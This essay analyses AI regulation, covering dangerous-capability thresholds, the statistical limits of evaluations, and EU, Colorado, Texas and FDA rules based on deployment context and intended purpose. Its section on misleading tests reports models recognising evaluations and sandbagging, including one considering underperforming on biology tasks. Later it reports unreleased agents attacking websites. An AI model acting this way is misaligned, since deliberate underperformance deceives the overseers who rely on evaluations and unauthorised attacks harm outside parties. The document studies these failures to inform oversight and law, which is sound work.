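The results for known weapons were mixed. The model reached the marks for expert ratings, long tasks and image questions, but missed the virology protocol mark by a wide margin. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed this threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. It judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

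For new weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad. It also found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though it held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model. The threshold for possible sabotage did apply, as it had to some previous models, and Anthropic judged that risk very low but higher than before. (None of these decisions kept the model from general release. Anthropic withheld it mainly because of its hacking skills.)

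OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a comparable but larger trial. OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result is weak evidence about today's danger because GPT-4 is far behind current models, but it shows that even a trial with 100 people can be too small to establish whether a modest effect is real.

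### What fifty failures prove

Suppose the developer of the programming assistant from the first section has it attack a test network 50 times, and every attempt fails. If the assistant's true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. A common convention is to rule out only those values of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the solution of

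(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. A perfectly clean test is therefore still compatible with a success rate of roughly 6%.

As with the repeated break-ins in the previous section, a burglar who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed even at a rate that low. He has a 5% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and a 0.25% chance of failing 100 times. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 50 failures are too few to show it. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, the developer would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

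A computer can run thousands of hacking attempts, but biology trials need people, each of whom may work for 16 hours. None of the twelve biologists using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, but by the same formula, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 22%. The average of 4.3 critical failures suggests that most participants were some way from success, which a pass-or-fail result would not show.

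The calculation accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the test network is as hard to break into as the networks an attacker would choose, and that the attacker would use the model no better than the testers did.

### How a test can mislead

The second assumption often fails. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In a more recent test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of low-level computer code run faster. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work. The model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard supporting software and 427-fold with experimental software. Whether it passed the 200-fold mark therefore depended on the software testers built around it, and users may build something better after release.

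Tests also stop being useful once they are saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the test can no longer separate a worrying model from a harmless one. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models were below the threshold for automated research, since a model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher. Mythos Preview and the models just before it scored above the marks for top human performance on all of them. Passing does not prove that a model can replace a research team, so the tasks now provide little evidence either way. Anthropic instead looked for acceleration in the overall trend of its models' abilities and asked its staff about Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses. It described the trend as noisy and the staff reports as subjective.

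A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use. It might even perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the models recognised tests at significant rates. Models do not always reveal this in their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning is an incomplete check. Anthropic also saw the helpful-only version consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the sensitive biology tasks, and thought the effect too small to change its conclusions. That may be right, but this problem makes a model look safer than it is, and repeating the same test does not correct it.

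Even good evidence needs interpretation when a model is near a threshold, as the judgment on Mythos 5 shows. In the most worrying exercise, six teams had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

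Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might replace scarce expertise on some tasks. But the exercise had only six teams, and if all had been equally good, two non-specialist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the results cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold for new weapons but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. In April the company had acknowledged that the threshold's old wording about giving "significant help", read very literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models. On 26 May it adopted a narrower test of whether a model can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. The new wording is clearer and probably closer to the real danger.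 But Anthropic changed it two weeks before publishing its verdict on Mythos 5, and a threshold that a company can rewrite in this way does not bind it as a law would.

Outsiders can rarely check such verdicts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public reports seldom reveal exactly how an evaluation was run, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. They propose independent auditors with access to confidential information. Auditors could catch careless tests and results interpreted in the developer's favor, though they would face the same shortage of good tests.

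### Acting without a clear answer

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a test can be useful without being precise. Failing to detect a dangerous model could lead to many deaths, whereas unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy some users. A developer can therefore add safeguards when it cannot rule out a capability, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

In August 2026, OpenAI assessed whether Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. That threshold covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that preliminary tests and expert assessments could not rule out that Astra had reached it. The company tightened security, monitored the model's actions and paused internal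 work that did not meet the new standard. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, partly because of a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face.

With Mythos 5, Anthropic added safeguards for a capability threshold it believed the model had not crossed. The public version, Fable 5, was the same model with new classifiers that redirected requests involving advanced biological research to a weaker model. Vetted researchers could apply for fuller access.

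These cases are good evidence that uncertain results can lead to real precautions. But Anthropic now treats a new model of this kind as able to help with known weapons unless there is compelling evidence that it cannot, and the quick tests can no longer provide that evidence. In practice, the safeguards therefore apply to every leading model and the evaluation has little effect on which models get them, which is tolerable while the safeguard is a classifier.

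Precautions based on uncertain evidence become harder to justify as they grow more expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it reported the pause. Anthropic abandoned its implied promise to pause partly because it feared falling behind less careful competitors. It also found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

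A law could require the same caution of every developer by putting the burden of proof on them, as the EU does when a model exceeds its compute threshold. Somebody would still have to decide whether a developer's evidence was good enough. Anthropic recommends giving that decision to third parties, although for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its models.

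## What do rules based on deployment context catch and miss?

A law about particular uses can avoid most of these testing problems. It names a task, such as choosing whom to hire, and imposes duties on the companies that sell or use AI for that task, however capable the model is.

### A hiring tool under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes such systems as "high-risk" in two cases. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The AI must be the product or a safety component of it, and the product must need an outside assessment. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, which Agent Liability EU gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The employment entry, reproduced in Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, covers systems "intended to be used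 for" recruiting or selecting people, including tools that target job advertisements or filter applications.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

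The provider does most of its work before the sale. Under the Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must also test the tool against measures it chose in advance, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and write technical documentation. The supermarket, whose duties concern its own stores and staff, must assign people to oversee the tool, give it relevant data and keep its logs. Glacis puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

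This split matches what each company can know. The provider knows how the tool produces a score of 62, while the supermarket knows whether its managers ever interview anyone with that score.

### Four ways out of the list

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) allows this when the system is intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. A tool that only puts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify.

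The scoring tool would not qualify for the exemption, which never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as someone's performance at work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, which also rule out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This is sensible, because a manager with 400 applications to review in one afternoon will tend to follow the scores.

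The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, and capability tests run by developers have the same weakness. But the provider must document its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

### Why the duties have not started

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification, and more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Arba Kokalari, one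 of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the law, described it as "pressing the pause button" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

The delay will last longer than these dates suggest. A system already on the market before the deadline stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and further copies of the same version share that protection. The supermarket could therefore buy a 2027 hiring tool in 2029 without either company owing those duties. Providers have a reason to release early and then leave the design alone. (For systems intended for public authorities, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030.)

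Deployment context can still be a reasonable trigger for rules. But a law that covers hospitals, schools, banks and border posts needs standards and competent officials for all of them, and the EU did not have these ready in time.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in 2024. It would have regulated high-risk systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

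The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person. The tool must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The scoring tool meets this test. Californian rules that start on the same day cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), so an employer there has more reason to keep a recruiter who approves whatever the tool suggests.

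The table compares the main duties for a hiring tool under the EU law and the two Colorado laws.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | System intended for recruitment | High-risk system in decisions about jobs | Tool that materially influences such a decision |
| Developer | Manage risks, test and document before sale | Take care to avoid discrimination | Give employers documentation on uses, data and limits |
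| Employer | Oversee the tool, check its input data, keep logs | Take care to avoid discrimination, run a risk programme, assess impacts | Tell applicants, explain rejections, offer human review where commercially reasonable |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | Never | 1 January 2027 |

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says Colorado dropped the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the state's Attorney General. These would have made companies look for discrimination themselves. The new law relies much more on people to challenge decisions that go against them. A rejected applicant can get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, but cannot sue under the law. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

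Individual rights are a poor way to find discrimination. If the tool passes 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, a rejected woman may receive an accurate explanation of her own score without learning about the gap. An impact assessment could have exposed it by comparing the two groups. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to these tools, but they help only after someone suspects a problem.

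Several pressures brought the first law down. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its "complex compliance regime", and industry opposed it for two years. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the law violated free speech and equal protection. The federal Justice Department moved to join the case, and the state's Attorney General agreed to hold off on enforcing the law.

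Colorado is therefore weaker evidence against rules on use than it might seem. The legislature kept a similar list of consequential decisions and cut the duties attached to them. The lawsuit focused on the discrimination provisions, which would have been just as open to challenge if the law had used a different trigger. The episode does suggest that heavy duties are hard to defend politically when they fall on employers, lenders and landlords across a whole economy, because all of them have a reason to object.

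Some of the objectors also won exemptions. The new law largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which would include most hospitals. If the hospital from the first section were in Colorado, it could use a programming assistant to rank its emergency patients and owe little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology. The exemption therefore leaves hospital triage largely outside the law, even though triage is the kind of case that a rule on deployment context handles best.

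### The case for regulating uses

The harm an AI model causes often depends on the setting in which it is used, which can't be determined from the model alone. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the many applications of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical properties such as size and training compute. A lawyer worries that the model will invent cases, a parent that it will write something unsuitable for children, and a rejected applicant that it was biased. A rule for the whole model has to ignore these differences, so it becomes "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

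They also argue that a tool built for one task is easier to test than a general-purpose model, because it has an obvious target, a limited range of inputs and results that other testers can reproduce. A general-purpose model has none of these, and its behaviour on a given task changes with the instructions, extra training and software that a customer adds. Naming the use gives the evaluator a target. For example, an evaluator can test whether the supermarket's tool passes equally qualified men and women at the same rate, but not whether a model is "fair" in general.

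An article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues against relying on approval before release, because regulators cannot predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when they certified it. It adds that society already regulates people by activity, such as driving or practising medicine.

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) also use driving as an example, comparing experienced drivers taking large Ford pickups down a narrow street at 10 mph with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are plainly more dangerous, although the pickups are heavier and more powerful. This is a good argument against regulating by engine size alone. But road law also sets safety standards for the vehicles themselves, and usually requires a different licence for a heavy lorry, because a careless driver can do much more damage with some vehicles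 than with others. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may have a role in triggering closer scrutiny.

Rules based on deployment context can also draw on the expertise of existing regulators. An employment regulator knows how discrimination happens and what evidence proves it, and a medical regulator knows how doctors come to rely on a device. Wang and colleagues add that copyright, defamation and biological security each have their own experts, precedents and tolerance for risk, and that a single AI rulebook would erase these differences. This also counts against the EU's version of the approach, which applies one set of product-safety duties to all eight areas. Yusifli argues that such duties fail to address employers' power over their staff, and wants separate rules for AI at work.

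Rules on use can also be harder to dodge by changing the technology. Wang and colleagues describe what happened when EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and got commercially similar crops that may be no safer. A law about the crop's effects would have covered both. (Rules on use invite evasions too, such as the recruiter who approves every suggestion.)

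Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, when a rule on use is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They argue for acting early against catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, because punishing the user afterwards may come too late. They therefore disagree with supporters of capability thresholds much less than the usual slogans imply. Both sides can accept that a rule about hiring won't stop a pandemic and that a virology test won't protect job applicants.

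Even for weapons, they would look to controls outside the model. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and regulators can screen orders and license researchers. AI could weaken these controls, for example by finding a way to make the pathogen from ordinary materials. The approach is also less promising for hacking, where the attacker may need only a computer.

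### Uses that nobody listed

A list covers only the uses its drafters thought of. Modulos notes that the Commission's draft guidelines call Annex III "an exhaustive list", so a harmful use missing from it does not count as high-risk under that route. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. A chatbot that lonely people rely on for company does not fit clearly into any of those areas. If it proved seriously harmful, the Commission could not add it, and the EU would have to amend the Act, as it did in 2026 to ban systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

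General assistants make the problem worse. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, said that nobody can count the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, and compared regulating it use by use to a losing game of "whac-a-mole". The witness applied this only to the more extreme risks, which is fair because hiring and lending have been on regulators' lists for decades and are easy to anticipate.

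It is harder to notice when someone crosses into a listed use. Suppose a manager at a Colorado company uses a general assistant to improve a job advertisement. She then asks it to summarise forty applications so that she can read them faster, which the new law excludes because the tool is only organising information for a person. Next she asks which ten applicants look best. If she relies on the answer, the assistant has materially influenced a consequential decision, and her employer was required to notify all forty applicants beforehand. Probably nobody but the manager knows she asked that question.

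A company can buy a dedicated hiring tool and forbid staff to use anything else for hiring, and large employers may well do so. The less formal the use, the less likely anyone is to apply the law to it. Agents, which carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions, may rank applicants as part of a larger task without anyone asking them to. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this, since according to Arthur Cox they extend to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

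### Who does the work

Duties on deployers also duplicate work. If 5,000 employers use the same hiring tool and each spends 40 hours assessing it, the total is 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. Much of that time would go on asking the same questions about the same software, which the developer could answer once, with better information.

Each employer has to do some of the work itself, because a supermarket and a law firm will attract different applicants and use the scores differently. It is efficient for the developer to examine what is common to all customers and for each employer to examine the rest. Both the EU law and SB 26-189 try to divide the work this way by making developers pass information to deployers. This works well when the developer built the tool for hiring, but badly when an employer has adapted a general-purpose model whose developer may never have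 considered hiring. Wang and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes hard to divide once several companies have altered the same model, but they do not think this excuses the original developer, which still controls the core of the system and has far more resources than most of its customers.

### Use inside the developer's own company

Developers also use their models internally before release. Staff may have a model write code, run experiments or help train its successor, often with wide access to the company's computers. This internal use is a deployment context, and possibly a more dangerous one than use in most offices.

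EU law only partly covers a company's internal use of AI. For AI systems, the Act counts a company's own use in the Union as "putting into service". A developer in Dublin that screened job applicants with its own unreleased hiring system would therefore fall under the high-risk rules once they apply. The list of high-risk uses does not include writing software or doing AI research. For general-purpose models, the Act covers companies that place a model on the Union market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. That definition has no equivalent of "putting into service" to cover a company's own use.

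The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but that exception seems to be written for planned trials rather than for an agent that breaks out of a test. Some internal use of a model is arguably covered, because one of the Act's recitals exempts such use only where it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes most of the code in its products might struggle to qualify for that exemption. Still, a company that keeps a model to itself has a strong case that it has no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models.

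Rules based on deployment context can miss what developers do with unreleased models, and the incidents of 2026 made this gap serious. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States came from AI companies' own experiments. Safeguards for customers were irrelevant because the models had not been released. In the same month, Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, cited illegal actions by Anthropic's agents against government websites as a reason to regulate use, since nobody can guarantee how the technology will behave. Their reasoning is sound, but laws on use will help with such cases only if "use" includes developers' own activities.

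Regulators may not hear of such events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the scope of the Act's duty to report serious incidents is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

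In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If developers withhold models because of the danger, rules that apply only once a model is released or put to a listed use will miss the models they consider most dangerous. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

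A rule on deployment context could cover this in principle. A legislature could list running AI agents on AI research, with access to a developer's code and the internet, as a regulated use and treat the developer as a deployer. In the EU, the Commission could not add this use to Annex III itself, because AI research is not one of the annex's eight areas. Legislators would have to add it, and they would also have to narrow the exclusion for development. The rule would be harder to enforce than one on hiring, because a rejected applicant knows a decision was made and can complain, while people outside an AI company may not learn that a model exists until it has attacked their website.

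## What legal work does a stated purpose do?

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers a product only if it is intended for one of those uses, and the Act mostly lets the developer decide what the product is intended for. American medical-device law also depends on a product's intended use, but it lets officials look beyond what the maker says. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, liability depends on what a developer or deployer actually intended.

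### The developer's words in EU law

The definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12) of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces, includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The definition names only materials from the provider as evidence of that purpose. It does not list the provider's private emails or anything its customers do.

Under Article 3(13), "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can arise from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) points out that such misuse is not by itself part of the intended purpose. It therefore cannot make a system high-risk, and it matters only once the system is in that class for another reason. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must plan for recruiters who misuse it, but the high-risk rules do not require such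 planning for a product outside the class, however predictable the misuse.

The stated purpose also determines what a high-risk system must do well, because the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer feeds it attendance records and uses it to choose which employees to promote, it has probably changed the purpose, and the system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the high-risk requirements. If the retailer only extends the tool to all the jobs it advertises, it is unclear whether the purpose has changed. Later changes are compared with the original assessment, so a provider that describes its product broadly does more work at the start and less later.

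### Can a developer exclude the high-risk uses?

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, forbidding hiring, triage and the other listed uses in the terms of a general-purpose system is not enough on its own to keep it out of the high-risk class. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the same use. The provider has to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

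The table applies the draft to the programming assistant from the first section. The software is identical in every row.

| What the developer writes | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Every document describes help with programming and nothing else | Not high-risk |
| The brochure offers help to "every department", and no document excludes hiring or triage | High-risk |
| The terms forbid hiring, but the brochure shows a recruiter making a shortlist | High-risk |
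| The brochure offers general office help, and every document names and excludes each listed use | Probably not high-risk |

DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers already advertise their systems for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to word their marketing and contracts carefully and to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk product. This is sound legal advice, but it exposes a weakness in using stated purpose as the trigger, since the easiest way for a provider to avoid the high-risk class is to change its marketing.

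Another law firm's commentary, William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, warns that exclusions need "coherent operational substance". That might mean blocking the excluded uses or at least monitoring for them. Either would be a stronger requirement than the draft's, which is about how a provider describes its limits.

The Commission's reading also may not survive. The Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider has specified, whereas the draft guidelines infer it partly from what the system can do and how people will predictably use it. The Commission could reply that a company advertising a tool for everything has specified hiring as one of its uses. That argument is persuasive for the brochure addressed to every department, but less so for a company that publishes a chat box with hardly any description. The guidelines are not binding,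 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

Suppose the developer has excluded triage everywhere, and the hospital uses the assistant for triage anyway. Article 25 can then move the provider's duties to the hospital for changing the system's purpose. When that happens, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the original developer is no longer the provider of that specific system. (The same happens when someone puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it.)

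The developer must normally help its successor by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A consistent exclusion therefore keeps the product out of the high-risk class and removes the duty to cooperate with a customer who ignores the exclusion.

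The wording of a brochure can thus decide who must test and document the system. If the developer marketed the assistant for every department, the developer is the provider and the hospital is only a deployer. If the developer excluded triage, the hospital has to test and document a system that it did not build and cannot easily inspect. The European Parliament's research service reported that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, so the hospital would also have few standards to follow.

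Schnurr points to another paragraph of Article 25 as a possible remedy. It requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and access they will provide, and it has no exemption for suppliers that ruled out high-risk use. It is unclear whether a developer that avoids the first duty by ruling out such use must still meet this one.

It is also unclear how much a customer must do to change a purpose. In Schnurr's clearest example, a company connects its own software to a general-purpose system, sends it CVs with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider without making any technical change to the system. He is less sure about a personnel department whose staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, or about university teachers who use one to draft exam questions and model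 answers.

He warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support the series in which he writes, and companies like these have an interest in where the threshold falls. His warning is still fair, because most offices could not carry out a conformity assessment. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* quotes a lawyer who calls the provision potentially a "massive time bomb", since a company could become a provider without realising it. In the article's hypothetical, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but a customer's employee does it anyway.

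Article 25 is hard to interpret partly because of how intended purpose is defined. If it means what the provider specified in its documents, a customer cannot change it just by using the product differently. Article 25 could be read to require some decision by the customer, such as adopting a written procedure or a prompt template for ranking applicants, but then informal use would not be covered. It could also be read to cover any actual use for a listed task, but then the trigger would be deployment context rather than stated purpose.

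Agents fit the rule even less well, because when an agent ranks applicants as part of another task, neither its developer nor the employer chose that purpose. Schnurr thinks the rule is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Looking past the label in American medical-device law

American law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A sleep-tracking app is a device if it is sold to diagnose sleep apnoea, but may not be one if it is sold for general interest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, therefore needs a way to establish what a maker intends.

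The rule, *Meaning of intended uses* in the online federal code, refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's label. Officials infer this intent from outward evidence and need not accept the maker's own account. The FDA revised the rule in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). The marked-up text in King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* shows that the maker's expressions "determined" its intent under the old wording, whereas intent "may be shown" by them under the new wording.

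The revised rule also names the product's design or composition as evidence. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists much more that the agency may consider:

- a company's directions to its sales force
- internal documents
- claims the company never made in public
- the product's well-known uses and abuses
- what consumers intend to do with it

Suppose, as in the first section, that the programming assistant's brochure mentions only code but the sales team tries to sell the product to hospitals. In the EU, what the sales team tells a hospital might count as a statement by the provider, but the definition does not list the emails planning the campaign. An American official could use both the sales team's statements and the emails.

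Design is better evidence of purpose for some products than for others. If a herbal supplement contains a prescription drug, its purpose is clear whatever the label says. A general-purpose model's ability to interpret admission notes does not show that it is meant for medical use, because it can interpret almost any text. Training by the developer on thousands of triage records would be stronger evidence.

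The FDA had most trouble deciding what to infer about a maker's intent from its knowledge of how a product is used. Doctors may prescribe an approved product for a use the agency has not approved, and makers often find out. If knowing were enough to prove intent, a company could need approval for a use it had never promoted. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), the agency kept knowledge as evidence of intent in a 2017 version of the rule, and the resulting outcry forced the agency to propose another. Under the 2021 rule, knowledge alone does not show that the maker of an approved device intends a new use.

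This problem would be more acute for AI developers, because those that sell access to their models can often see what customers ask for. A developer would have a reason not to read its logs if knowledge alone triggered duties. But if knowledge never counted, it could see triage use of its model grow for years and have no duties, as long as it did not advertise that use. The FDA weighs knowledge together with other evidence, which seems better than either rule, though it leaves companies less certain of their duties.

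### Actual intent in Texas

The clearest example of an AI law built on intent is the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. An unsuccessful bill of December 2024, summarised in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, would have required impact assessments for high-risk systems. Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* notes that the law the governor signed in June 2025 has no high-risk category. The law's main prohibitions depend on intent, though some of its duties do not, such as a government agency's duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

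Nobody may develop or deploy a system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime, or "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Two other clauses apply only if there is a "sole intent", in one to infringe constitutional rights and in the other to produce child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

The word "sole" narrows the clause considerably. The clause covers an app built only to produce unlawful deepfakes. An image generator that also makes advertisements and birthday cards has other purposes, so its developer falls outside the clause even if it knows about the abuse and profits from it. This protects useful tools, but it also protects developers who are careless with them.

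Intent matters just as much in the discrimination clause. The hiring tool from the previous section passes 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. Lawyers call such a gap a disparate impact, and under the Texas act it is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The gap can be part of a case, but an investigator would need further evidence, such as an email asking for fewer women or a design choice with no other plausible explanation. If the company kept selling the tool after its own tests revealed the gap, that would prove it knew about the gap, but a court might not accept it as proof of intent.

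Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the clause changes little, according to Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas* (2025). *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025) finds that the act places most of its burdens on government bodies and very few on private employers.

Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. After a complaint through an official website, the attorney general may demand a "high-level description" of the system's purpose, intended use and deployment context, along with information about its data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. Most of this is the company's own account. To get emails or design records, the attorney general would have to use the power to request other relevant documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. But someone has to complain first,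 and a rejected applicant seldom has any sign of what the developer intended.

The company then has 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can sue. A grace period makes sense for a missing notice but is odd for deliberate wrongdoing, because a company that set out to discriminate can avoid a penalty by stopping, documenting the fix and changing its policies. If it does not, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers incurable, plus daily penalties if the violation continues.

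Under the act, a developer is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way. It also has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own testing, which gives developers less reason to avoid looking for problems. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so the act does little to prevent harm before release.

### What a declaration is worth

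A trigger based on stated purpose lets an honest developer work out its duties early, and it also protects useful tools. A security company can sell a tool for finding flaws without answering for every criminal who gets hold of it. This matches how people ordinarily assign blame, since they judge someone who sells a tool for a crime more harshly than someone whose customer misuses it. A purpose rule can also cover products too weak to meet a capability threshold. A crude program that writes letters to defraud pensioners would fall far below any such threshold, but its seller has to tell fraudsters what it is for.

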